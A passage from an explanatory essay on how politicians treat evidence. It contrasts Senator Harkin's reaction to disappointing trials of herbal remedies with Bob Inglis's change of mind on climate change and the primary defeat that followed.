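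The centre paid for careful trials, and many of the results were disappointing. Echinacea did not help against colds, saw palmetto did not help men with enlarged prostates, and ginkgo did not prevent dementia. At a Senate hearing in 2009, Harkin said the centre had fallen short by concentrating on "disproving things rather than seeking out and approving". He had backed independent evaluation, but he was objecting to the results rather than the researchers' methods, and he seems to have decided in advance what they should find.

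A voter would have had to look at both Harkin's budget votes and the hearing to judge how he used evidence. He deserves credit for creating a body that could prove him wrong, because a politician who only wanted to promote bee pollen would not have funded randomised trials. But his remark is a reason to doubt that the results would change his mind.

Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina, has a nearly opposite record. While serving in the House from 1993 to 1999, he dismissed climate change before looking at the evidence. He later said that all he knew about the issue was that Al Gore was for it, so he was against it.

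He returned to the House in 2005, after his son urged him to do better on the environment. On a trip to Antarctica with the House science committee, he learned from scientists what ice cores reveal about the atmosphere of the past. He changed his mind, and in 2009 he introduced a bill to tax carbon and cut payroll taxes by the same amount. He also voted against the Democrats' own climate bill that year. He had accepted the finding but not the other party's policy, so a voter who judged him only by that vote would have thought he still rejected the science.

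Inglis does well on accepting a finding that hurt his side and on revising his position, but less well on timing. Scientists had published important results from Antarctic ice cores in the 1980s, before he first entered Congress, so the evidence was available the whole time he was dismissing it. He didn't look at it until his family and a trip to Antarctica prompted him to. His change of mind on climate also doesn't show how he would have treated evidence on vaccines or pesticides.

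But he was not faking. His new position was unpopular with the Republicans who chose the party's candidate in his district, so he would not have adopted it just to win votes. He defended it to them, and in June 2010 he lost the nomination with less than a third of the vote. Climate was not the only reason, since he had also supported the 2008 bank bailout.
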